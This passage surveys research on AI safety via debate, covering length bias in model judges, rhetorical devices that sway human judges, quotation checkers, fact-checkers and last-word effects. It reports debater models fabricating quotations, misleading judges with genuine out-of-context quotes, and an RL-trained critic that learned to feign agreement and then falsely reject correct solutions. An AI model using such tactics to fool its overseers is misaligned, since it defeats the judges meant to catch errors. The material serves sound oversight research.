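The same calculation would work for debaters. Suppose that X has a quality advantage of 0.2 over Y, that φ is 0.9, and that X's speeches are longer by exactly s. Leaving out question difficulty, the sum is 0.2 + 0.9 × tanh(1), or about 0.89, which corresponds to a win rate of 71%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is 55%, so the length term accounts for most of X's lead. If the length difference doubled, X's unadjusted win rate would rise only to 74%, and the adjusted rate would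 stay at 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking the same models to answer briefly, normally, or in as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Unadjusted: brief / normal / detailed | Length-controlled: brief / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |
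| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |

Adding one line to the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate against its own normal answers. Adjusting for length removed most of this effect for GPT-4 Turbo and all of it for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still did better when it wrote more, perhaps because the adjustment was incomplete or because its longer answers really were better.

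The adjusted ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was weak (p = 0.07). Agreement with voters is a limited test because people may also favour long answers. Debate experiments have an answer key, so they can provide a better test by checking whether adjusted ratings predict judge accuracy more closely than unadjusted ratings do.

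The method needs a lot of data. Dubois and colleagues could estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of more than 120 models, whereas a debate study may have only a few debaters. The method also needs speeches of different lengths, and a strict word limit may leave too little variation to estimate φ.

A developer could exploit the adjustment by cutting short a model's answers to the instructions it handles badly. Short answers would then coincide with losses, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the adjustment would cancel them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues put a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's quality.

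Something similar could happen unintentionally in a debate. A debater defending a wrong answer may write little because there is little in the story to cite. If it then loses, an adjustment for length could attribute the loss to brevity and make the wrong side look stronger than it was.

### When the extra words are evidence

Suppose the debater with the correct answer wins 80 of 100 debates in which it writes more than its opponent, and 60 of another 100 in which both write the same amount. Its win rate is 70% overall and 60% at equal lengths. This ten-point difference could come from a judge who favors long speeches, in which case controlling for length removes a bias. It could also come from a careful judge if the longer speeches each contained a second passage of evidence for the correct answer, in which case controlling for length removes the effect of that evidence. A regression that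 uses only verdicts and word counts will give the same result in both cases, because those data are identical.

A word limit creates the same problem earlier, because the debater may have to leave out the second passage. The limit can also hurt one side more than the other. A misleading quotation takes up one line, but answering it can require the lines around it and an explanation of what they change. Some correct answers also need a longer argument than others. Khan and colleagues examined human judges' mistakes in debates and found that in 14% of the mistakes, the correct answer depended on large inferences beyond the text. They don't attribute these mistakes to the word limit, but explaining a chain of inferences takes more space than pointing to a sentence.

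An experimenter can separate the two explanations by editing the speeches. Adding fifty words of padding to the shorter speech should sway a judge who likes length but not a careful judge. Replacing the second passage with filler of the same length should matter to the careful judge.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a version of this test on AI judges of ordinary answers. In some pairs, the longer answer was the shorter one padded with filler. In others, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, so the longer answer deserved to win. On the pairs with filler, three of the five judges preferred the longer answer, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). On the truncated pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. If the test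 had measured only how often the longer answer won, Claude and GPT-4o would have looked biased on the truncated pairs, even though they were judging correctly.

Other recent measurements disagree about how common the bias still is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports bias scores below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and suggests that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds a verbosity bias in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested, even though their position bias had almost disappeared.

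The studies vary length in different ways and use different scoring scales, so their results may not conflict. *Reliability without Validity* cautions that its finding rests on one scoring rubric and one measure of length differences. For debate, it is safest to assume that a result for one judge doesn't carry over to another. A judge that ignores padding in a chatbot's answer might still be swayed by padding in a debate about a story the judge can't read, where a long speech is easy to mistake for a well-supported one.

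### Changing one side's rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried the editing approach on debates with human judges. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious. The judges read the debate but not the story.

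Each debate had six speeches. The two sides first recounted the facts, each emphasising those that suited its case, then made their accusations, and finally rebutted each other. The instructions forbade both sides from inventing facts. Side A always spoke first.

For each story, the researchers generated one baseline debate in plain language. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four devices:

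- **Anchoring.** The debater presents one reason as the starting point, returns to it, and treats later evidence as a question of whether it outweighs that reason.
- **Fallacies.** The debater relies on one of seven common errors of reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim or pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language that adds no information.
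- **Verbosity.** The debater writes noticeably more than the baseline version of the same side.

The experiment applied every device both to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing the innocent suspect. This counterbalancing separates the effect of a device from the advantage of being right. Each device had two versions per side, so with the baselines there were 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

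Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate, with a small bonus for identifying the culprit. Excluding 31 of them, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, left 369 participants, of whom 72 had read a baseline debate and 297 a manipulated one.

The main analysis is a logistic regression with a single predictor:

log( P(A) / (1 − P(A)) ) = α + βX

P(A) is the probability that a participant chooses side A. X is +1 if side A uses a device, −1 if side B does, and 0 in a baseline debate. β is zero if the devices have no effect and positive if they shift participants towards the side that uses them. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which convert to a 69.3% chance that side A wins when it uses a device and a 52.0% chance when side B does.

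Moving a device from B to A changes X by two, so the researchers take half the difference between these probabilities as the average effect of using a device. This effect is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002).

When Liu and colleagues estimated each device separately, all four effects were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant:

| Device | Participants | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
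|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Verbosity came closest to statistical significance, with p = 0.052 before correction for testing four devices and 0.209 after it. It also had the largest estimate, but the four estimates differ by much less than their margins of error, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.956). The results therefore give no reason to think that verbosity is the most effective device.

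The participants were poor at noticing the devices. After giving their verdicts, they reported whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a baseline debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a device, and 11% identified the device as well. Experience with judging debates did not reliably help.

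Participants who correctly identified the side that used the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that people who recognise a device may discount the argument. Given the order of the questions, participants who had already rejected a side may instead have been more willing to call it biased. Accuracy was almost the same for participants who recognised the side (52%) and those who did not (51%).

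### What the 8.6 points measure

The pooled result is reasonable evidence that presentation can influence human debate judges. It is weaker evidence of how much presentation would influence them in practice, mainly because of how the researchers chose and built the debates.

Six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every manipulated debate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those on the baseline version. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The estimate therefore applies to rhetoric that had already moved at least one AI judge, and an ordinary debater might gain less from jargon or padding.

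This selection also makes the experiment resemble best-of-N sampling, so the results may be quite a good guide to how debaters behave under that kind of pressure. But the models might have responded to something other than the device, because each rewritten speech differs from the baseline in many small ways. The screening would favour a version that happened to state the evidence more clearly.

The opponents in these debates never responded to the rhetorical devices. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Even in the baseline, each debater replied to a fixed summary of the opposing claim and not to its actual wording, so it could not point out when the other side distorted its argument. The researchers therefore measured the effect of rhetoric that no opponent exposes. They also never gave devices to both sides at once, although two debaters with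 the same incentives would probably both learn to use them.

The regression assumes that a device helps either side equally on the log-odds scale, but the baseline results don't fit that assumption very well. With no device in use, 70.8% of participants chose side A, well above the regression's estimate of 61.0%. When side A used a device, 66.9% chose side A, so the devices seem not to have helped it. When side B used one, side A's share fell to 49.7%. The baseline group had only 72 people, so the gap between the observed and estimated baselines could be due to chance. The comparison between devices on side A and devices on side B is more reliable, with 297 people, but it doesn't measure how much each side gained over plain speech.

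The devices did not reduce accuracy overall, because half of them helped the correct side. Participants chose correctly about 51% of the time with or without a device, compared with 50% for guessing. A debater who used the devices only for wrong answers would make the judge less accurate, but most of these participants were already close to guessing. People who have good reasons to prefer one side may be harder to sway.

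Accuracy did seem to depend heavily on speaking order. It was 63% when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second (p < 0.001). The researchers treat this as an effect of position and say they balanced the speaking order. But they balanced it only across stories, never within one. That side spoke first in every debate about the quarterback or the necklace and second in every debate about the briefcase or the trophy, so differences between the two pairs of stories could also explain the gap.

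Among the participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback story, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The trophy and briefcase debates differed by 22 points even though they had the same speaking order. The AI judges' results suggest that these two stories were not harder in every respect. On the baseline debates, the AI judges were right in 8 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke second, as it did in these stories, and in 5 of 12 when it spoke first. Human judges may well favour the first speaker, but showing this would require running each story in both orders.

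Having only four stories also limits the main result. The researchers calculated the interval from 2.9 to 14.2 by repeatedly resampling the participants' verdicts, so it accounts for the chance selection of participants but not for the choice of stories. Another four mysteries might give a larger or smaller effect.

The researchers define verbosity as using more words than necessary, but they lengthened the speeches by adding content. They gave the accusation a second reason to suspect the accused, with its own facts from the story, and gave the rebuttal a second reason to clear the other suspect. In the necklace story, the main reason to suspect the culprit, Fiona, was that her high heels could have left the marks in the bedroom carpet. The additional reason was that her purse could have hidden the necklace and that she had gone near the bedroom. Someone who found the longer accusation more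 convincing might have been weighing the evidence properly.

For example, the additional reason prepared against the innocent suspect, a colonel, was his baggy suit with large pockets. One participant read a debate in which the colonel's accuser used the verbosity device and sided with the accuser, explaining that the pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. The verdict was wrong, and the device may have caused it, but the participant was responding to a fact about the case, not to the number of words.

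The 11.1 points for verbosity therefore combine the effects of length and additional evidence. The other three devices are less open to this objection because they left the supporting facts unchanged. Their estimates average about 8 points, so the pooled shift probably doesn't come only from the extra reasons in the verbosity condition, although none of the three estimates is significant alone. To measure the effect of length itself, an experimenter could add a version that states both reasons in as few words as the baseline uses for one, and another that expands the single reason to the length of the verbose speech without adding facts.

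## Checking quotations and factual claims

In a debate about a hidden passage, the judge can't check a debater's quotations against the text. Experimenters therefore have a program do this and show the judge which quotations match. This makes invented quotations easy to spot, but a debater can still mislead the judge with a genuine line or with a claim that contains no quotation.

### How a quotation checker works

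Suppose the story about the captain who turned his ship around contains this invented passage:

> "We haven't the fuel to go on," Captain Orr told the passengers, and they went quietly back to their cabins. On the bridge, the fuel gauge stood at full. "Better they believe that," he told the mate, "than hear there is fever at the colony."

In the system that Khan and colleagues used, debaters put tags around every quotation. A program removes punctuation from both the tagged words and the whole story, converts them to lower case, and searches the story for the quotation. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified otherwise. The program ignores untagged text in ordinary quotation marks, which the AI judge is instructed to treat as unverified.

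| Debater's tagged quotation | Marker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "we havent the fuel to go on" | Verified | The program ignores capitals and punctuation |
| "We haven't any fuel to go on" | Unverified | One word differs |
| "We haven't the fuel ... there is fever at the colony" | Unverified | The debater skipped the words in between |
| "The tanks ran dry at noon" | Unverified | The story has no such line |

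AI judges read the markers as part of the transcript, while human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The opponent also saw the markers from the next round on. An inaccurate quotation got the same marker whether the debater had one word wrong or had invented the whole sentence.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described a similar system with a stricter match. It marked a quotation as unverified even when the debater had made a harmless slip, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations, so an honest debater could lose some of its evidence. A looser match can accept a false quotation. If an engineer in the story says "No, fuel remains in the tanks," a debater could quote it as "No fuel remains in the tanks." Once the program removes the comma, the two are identical, and the judge would see a verified quotation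 with the opposite meaning.

Radhakrishnan's debaters were versions of Claude 2, and each wrote a single statement without seeing the other side's. The judge was right on 73.1% of 500 test questions before it was trained to judge, and on 77.7% afterwards. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so the debaters' statements added between 6 and 11 points. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Because neither debater could reply, the quotation-checking program was the only safeguard against bad evidence, and it could not detect when a genuine quotation was taken out of context.

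Radhakrishnan also put no limit on how much a debater could quote. A debater could have pasted in the whole story, turning the debate into an ordinary reading test. But the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training, so he did not need to add a penalty.

### How often debaters invented quotations

Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in their self-play debates on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations and had a notably lower share of unverified ones than the other models. Claude debaters quoted most often but used shorter quotations. Among versions of the same model, the more persuasive ones used more verified quotations, and weaker debaters were more likely to repeat their own quotations.

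An unverified quotation may be only a mistake, so the researchers tested separately for fabrication. They measured each quotation's similarity to the story by their shared n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words or characters. They counted a quotation as fabricated if it was more than seven words long and had zero similarity. By this test, GPT-4-Turbo fabricated fewer quotations than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

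The test probably misses many fabrications. An invented sentence that shares a common phrase with the story has a similarity above zero, so the test does not count it. The test also misses short inventions. If the story did not contain the line "We haven't the fuel to go on," a debater could invent it and the test would not count it, because it has exactly seven words. The test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them made up evidence.

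Best-of-N sampling, which selected speeches for persuasiveness, raised the average number of verified quotations for every underlying model. This is probably because the program checked the quotations in each candidate speech before the second model chose among them, and that model was instructed not to trust unverified ones. If it had ignored the verification markers, the same procedure could have favored invented quotations, which a debater can tailor to its argument. A debater trained against such a judge might then learn to produce them.

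Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations mattered by running three versions of their debates, in which debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was least accurate as a judge when it saw only arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, and much less accurate when it saw both. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

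So the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. An experimenter who wanted only accuracy on these stories might ban arguments and allow only quotations. The researchers kept arguments because people find debates easier to read with them and because such debates are closer to how people use language models. A ban would also fail on questions whose answers depend on inference, since quotations alone don't show how one line bears on another.

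### Judges who believed unverified quotations

Khan and colleagues' AI judges sometimes ignored the markers, despite an instruction not to trust unverified quotations. The researchers classed this as a form of sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what someone says.

Researchers tested whether the judge used the markers that show which quotations are verified. They took finished transcripts on 150 questions and changed only the markers, relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified in some copies and removing the markers in others. With the first version of the judge's instructions, accuracy was about the same in every copy, so the judge was giving no weight to the markers.

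The researchers then explained the quotation system more explicitly and told the judge to consider, before its verdict, whether it could trust each debater's arguments based on verified quotations. With these instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct side's were.

This is good evidence that the judge had begun to use the markers. It also shows how much harm a checker's mistakes can do, since the judge discounted the relabelled quotations even though they were genuine. A strict program that rejects an honest debater's quotation over a harmless slip would do the same damage. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model that criticised drafts point out unverified quotations so that the debater could correct the wording, although the critic itself sometimes misquoted the story.

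Of the 16 human judges who answered the researchers' questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when making a decision. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations, which happened in 67% of cases. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations. None of the mistakes came from the correct side using unverified quotations. Invented quotations therefore don't seem to have been the main cause of mistakes, but the researchers had no category for invented quotations from the wrong side, so these could have misled some judges.

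### Human debaters with verified quotations

The human debates run by Michael and colleagues show how judges can go wrong when the quotations are genuine and the debaters know how to argue. The 19 participants, including 12 college debaters and six members of the research team, took turns debating and judging. A panel beside the debate on the judge's screen showed all the quotations in story order, which helped the judge work out how they fitted together.

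| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Judges of human debates saw about 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in human consultancies. The debate judges were still more accurate, so debate's advantage did not come from showing them more evidence. The researchers suggest that unquoted claims are more credible in a debate because the judge can take some reassurance from the opponent's failure to refute them. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to ask for more quotations.

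The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). The comparison was not fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 and the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June, when participants had more experience with debates.

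Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though the judge could ask them for more evidence. They could say that the story contained nothing to support the other answer. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. GPT-4 was much worse at fooling judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one, perhaps because they could tell from its clumsy lies which side it was on.

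The researchers also read the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. There were only about 25 of these, so each accounts for roughly four percentage points in the figures below, and a single debate could have several problems:

- In 38% of the mistakes, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the debater with the correct answer.
- In 29%, the debater with the wrong answer appealed to a mistaken intuition that the judge already had.
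- In 33%, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left no chance for a reply.
- In 21%, the debater with the correct answer didn't respond to the opponent's points.
- In 8%, the debater with the correct answer said something false and the opponent exposed it.

Judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to. This makes sense if lies mostly come from the debater defending the wrong answer. But debaters defending the correct answer sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Exposing a false statement in these cases pushes the judge towards the wrong answer.

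### How a genuine quotation can mislead

In the passage about Captain Orr, suppose one debater must argue that he turned around because he was short of fuel, and the other that he did so because of the fever. The first debater writes, "The captain's own words settle the question: 'We haven't the fuel to go on.'" The program marks the quotation as verified, and the captain did say those words, but the next two sentences of the story make clear that he was lying to the passengers.

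To expose this, the opponent has to find the lines that change the meaning and quote them exactly, so that they are verified too. It also has to explain how the two quotations fit together: the captain tells the passengers there is no fuel, but the gauge stands at full, and he then tells the mate why he wants the passengers to believe the tank is empty. Saying only that the quotation is out of context isn't enough, because a debater could say that about any quotation, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell whether the complaint is fair.

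The judge still has to accept that explanation. The first debater might reply that the gauge was broken, or that the captain spoke to the mate on another day. Michael and colleagues' second panel would help the judge by showing that the line about the gauge comes after the announcement, but not how many pages lie between them.

Khan and colleagues give an example in which the opponent succeeded. The question was about a girl named Teena who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. One answer said that they looked for radioactive minerals and had lunch, and the other said that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the hike. The debater defending the second answer, which was wrong, quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes word for word. The opponent pointed out that Eddie gave it at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

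In another of their debates, the debater with the wrong answer attributed a quotation to the wrong character, and the opponent noticed but didn't prove it. The question was what a character named Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul why he is on Earth, and Paul replies that he is researching for a meat trust. Paul then asks the narrator the same question, and the narrator says that he is scouting for "thrill tourists". The debater quoted the narrator's reply in full and attributed it to Paul.

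The opponent correctly said that these were the narrator's words. But in all three rounds it quoted the line about the meat trust without the words just before it, "I asked him," which show who was speaking. The judge favoured the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because it took the full highlighting of the quotation as support for the false attribution. The highlighting confirmed only that the words were in the story.

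A checker could prevent some of these errors by showing the judge the sentences before and after each quotation. This would have exposed the false attribution in the Tangier debate and the captain's lie. It wouldn't help when the relevant context is several pages away, and it would give the judge more to read. Similarly, Michael and colleagues advised judges of consultancies to ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, or to quote from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned.

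### Letting the judge check claims

Much of what debaters say about a story is in their own words, which string matching can't check. The judge can instead ask a model that can see the text whether a statement is true. One researcher tested this in 2026 and found that asking a few such questions made the judge less accurate.

The debates were about three invented continents, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page-long description of each. For each of 106 questions, one debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both debaters were copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, and both could see the description. Each debate had three rounds, and the researcher ran three debates per question, 318 in total.

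The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B model. It read the finished debate without seeing the description. It could then ask a fact-checker a fixed number of questions. The fact-checker was another copy of the 70B model and had the description. The judge had to ask whether the description supported an assertion from the debate. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

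The table gives the share of debates that the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With the 70B judge, the wrong side won about 6 of 318 debates when the judge could ask no questions and about 30 when it could ask two. The rise from 18.6% to 21.4% for the smaller judge could be chance. The perfect score with 20 questions could be chance too, because a wrong side with a true win rate of 5% would still lose all 39 of those debates about one time in seven.

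The researcher read the debates in which a judge was right without asking questions but wrong after asking them, and found two main causes. One, which accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, was that the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement from the correct side and the fact-checker said it was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text said that the party had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed," but the fact-checker answered "no."

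The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's cases. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the wrong side, then treated the confirmation as evidence for that side's conclusion. Something similar happened in the Tangier debate, where a genuine quotation lent credibility to a claim it didn't support.

Confirming a single statement should raise a judge's confidence only slightly. Suppose that 95% of the correct side's factual statements are true, and 70% of the wrong side's. A judge starts at 50% confidence in a debater and checks one of that debater's statements, chosen at random, with an error-free fact-checker. Its confidence should rise to 58% after a "yes" (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)) and fall to 14% after a "no" (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30)). If the fact-checker instead wrongly rejects one true statement in ten, a "no" is much weaker evidence and should lower the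 judge's confidence only to 28%.

Extra evidence can't lower a judge's accuracy on average if the judge knows how reliable it is and weighs it correctly. The drop in this experiment therefore came from how the judges used the fact-checker's answers, and doesn't mean checking claims is harmful in general. The researcher regarded the fact-checker's errors as mostly a flaw in the experiment, but thought more capable judges could still put too much trust in true but irrelevant statements, since people make the same mistake.

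The design limits the result in other ways. The 70B judge was already right 98% of the time without asking anything, so questions could raise its accuracy by at most about two percentage points but could lower it much more. No condition showed the judge only the question and the two answers, so it is hard to tell whether the debates produced that accuracy or the correct answers were easy to recognise. All the debaters and judges came from one family of models. The debaters also couldn't respond to the fact-checker, so the correct side had no chance to explain that the text didn't address a disputed point or that a confirmed fact was irrelevant.

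### When there is no source text

Many questions have no passage to quote from, so debaters need other evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could invent a whole story in which the wrong answer is correct. They suggest simulators for mathematics, experimental data for physics, and quotations from trusted publications for other subjects. Michael and colleagues add that debaters could run computer programs, link to web pages, or, on unsettled scientific questions, propose experiments for the judge to carry out.

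Program output and web pages can mislead in the same way as a genuine quotation. Suppose a debater claims that a program finds the largest number in any list, and shows that it returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5. The judge can reproduce that output. But the program starts with 0 as its largest number so far and replaces it only when it finds something larger, so it returns 0 for the list −3, −8, −5. To expose the error, the opponent has to find a list on which the program fails and run it in front of the judge. A text-matching program can confirm that a web page contains the quoted words, but not that they are true.

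Some knowledge is hard to support with any short piece of evidence. A model may have learned a fact in training without being able to cite its source, or it may have something like an expert's intuition, built from thousands of examples, that no single example would justify. Michael and colleagues found that judges needed to see only a few per cent of a story to settle most questions, but they caution that these kinds of knowledge may be harder to condense.

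The remaining safeguard is the opponent. A judge has some reason to accept a claim that the opponent doesn't dispute, but that reason is weak when the opponent can't find the error either. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. As Michael and colleagues recount, the debater with the wrong answer could make a long argument of many small steps. Both debaters knew that the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was mistaken. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their own debates, where debaters could settle disputes by quoting the story.

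## Concessions, reversals and the last word

When a debater admits something that hurts its own case, the judge has good reason to believe it, even without a quotation to check. But the admission does little to hurt the debater's chances if the judge then forgets it, or if the debater can withdraw it once the opponent has no turn left. Honest and dishonest debaters can both write "my opponent is right", so a control has to cover what a debater does after conceding.

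### Three responses to an opponent

In the story about Captain Orr, one debater argues that he turned around for lack of fuel, and the opponent objects that the gauge stood at full. The first debater might reply, "The gauge did stand at full, but full tanks couldn't take the ship to the colony and back." This is an honest concession. The new claim is still wrong, but it is narrower and easier to check, because the two sides now agree about the gauge and the judge only has to find out how far the ship could travel.

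The debater might instead reply, "My opponent is right that the gauge stood at full. But the captain turned back because the tanks had run dry." This tactic, concede-then-reassert, lets the debater sound fair-minded while defending a conclusion that the admission rules out.

A debater needs at least two turns to make a late reversal. Suppose the opponent had begun by writing, "The fuel explanation looks right to me." With nothing to answer, the first debater would spend its last speech repeating its case. The opponent would then close with, "The fuel explanation is false, because the gauge stood at full." The objection is true, but the first debater would have no turn left to bring up the ship's range, and it couldn't have answered a false objection either.

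After an honest concession, a debater changes its claim or explains why the admitted fact doesn't matter, whereas in concede-then-reassert it repeats the claim without doing either. Reversals are harder to classify because a critic may find a real error on a second reading, but an honest critic can say what it missed the first time.

A control that punished every admission would deprive the judge of useful information. Suppose 60% of a proposer's solutions are correct, and the critic confirms 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A judge who knows these rates should be 92% confident in a solution that the critic confirms (0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04)) and 25% confident in one that it disputes (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36)). If the critic disputes every solution, the judge should stay at 60% until it has examined the objection itself. Punishing admissions would also push a debater with the correct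 answer to defend any detail it had misread.

### A critic that agreed first and attacked last

The clearest example of late reversal comes from a 2026 experiment. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed fixed during training.

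In the two-turn protocol, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded. The four-turn protocol added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer without a critic, rewarding it either for the judge's approval or for matching the answer key.

In the four-turn debates, the critic learned to write at first that the proposal appeared correct and then declare it incorrect in its final turn. The researchers call this a "back-stab". The critic also learned to condemn solutions whether or not they contained an error, for example by insisting in emotive language that a solution was not a complete proof.

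The judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, which was almost always right at the start. It also began to reject more correct proposals, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The proposals nevertheless became more accurate throughout training. With the Llama judge, proposers trained in either debate protocol ended up with accuracy between that of proposers trained on the judge's approval alone and that of proposers trained with the answer key. With the stronger judge, the four training methods gave similar results.

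A proposer can keep improving under such a judge because training compares its solutions to the same question with one another. In a hypothetical example, the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 10% after the critic has learned its tactics. If four of eight solutions to a question are correct, the average reward falls from 0.65 to 0.20. Correct solutions still receive a higher reward than the average, by 0.10 instead of 0.25, so training still favours them, but less strongly.

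Like MCC, the judge's agreement with the truth can fall just because more of the solutions are correct. The share of correct proposals that the judge rejects is therefore a better measure of the critic's effect.

These results come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other runs were consistent with them. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of this dataset before training. This may have encouraged false objections, since a critic that sees few wrong solutions can gain mainly by attacking correct ones.

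The experiment also doesn't show whether agreeing first made the critic's later attack more effective. Agreement may have helped by giving the proposer nothing to rebut. Or the judge may have responded mostly to the final turn, so that training did little to change the critic's first response. The agreement could then have been left over from the debaters' original instructions, which encouraged them to seek the truth. Replacing the agreement with a neutral remark and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged would help to show whether it influenced the judge.

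### The advantage of speaking last

The researchers say the critic behaved this way because the game always rewarded it for persuading the judge that the proposal was wrong and always gave it the last word.

The last word can help a debater because the judge gives more weight to what it read most recently, or because the opponent can't reply. Showing the judge the same speeches in a different order can reveal a preference for recent text, but the opponent still has no chance to answer the final speech.

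Speaking first can also be an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model and two weaker ones took turns discussing a question, and the majority answer became the group's answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. These discussions had no judge, so the result probably reflects how early speeches shape later ones. It doesn't rule out a last-speaker advantage in front of a judge.

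Adding a rebuttal gives the proposer, Alice, the last word. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, this made no difference with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, verdicts tracked correctness best when Alice could rebut Bob's critique, less well when the debate ended with the critique, and worst when there was no critic. The accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. However, Alice also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob in the rebuttals.

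In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested rebuttals without training the debaters. It used best-of-N sampling to select the solutions most likely to win, then checked how many were correct. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered accuracy, so the last word seems to have helped wrong solutions win in that case.

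A rebuttal also adds text. To partly control for this, the group gave a proposer without a critic as much extra thinking space as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

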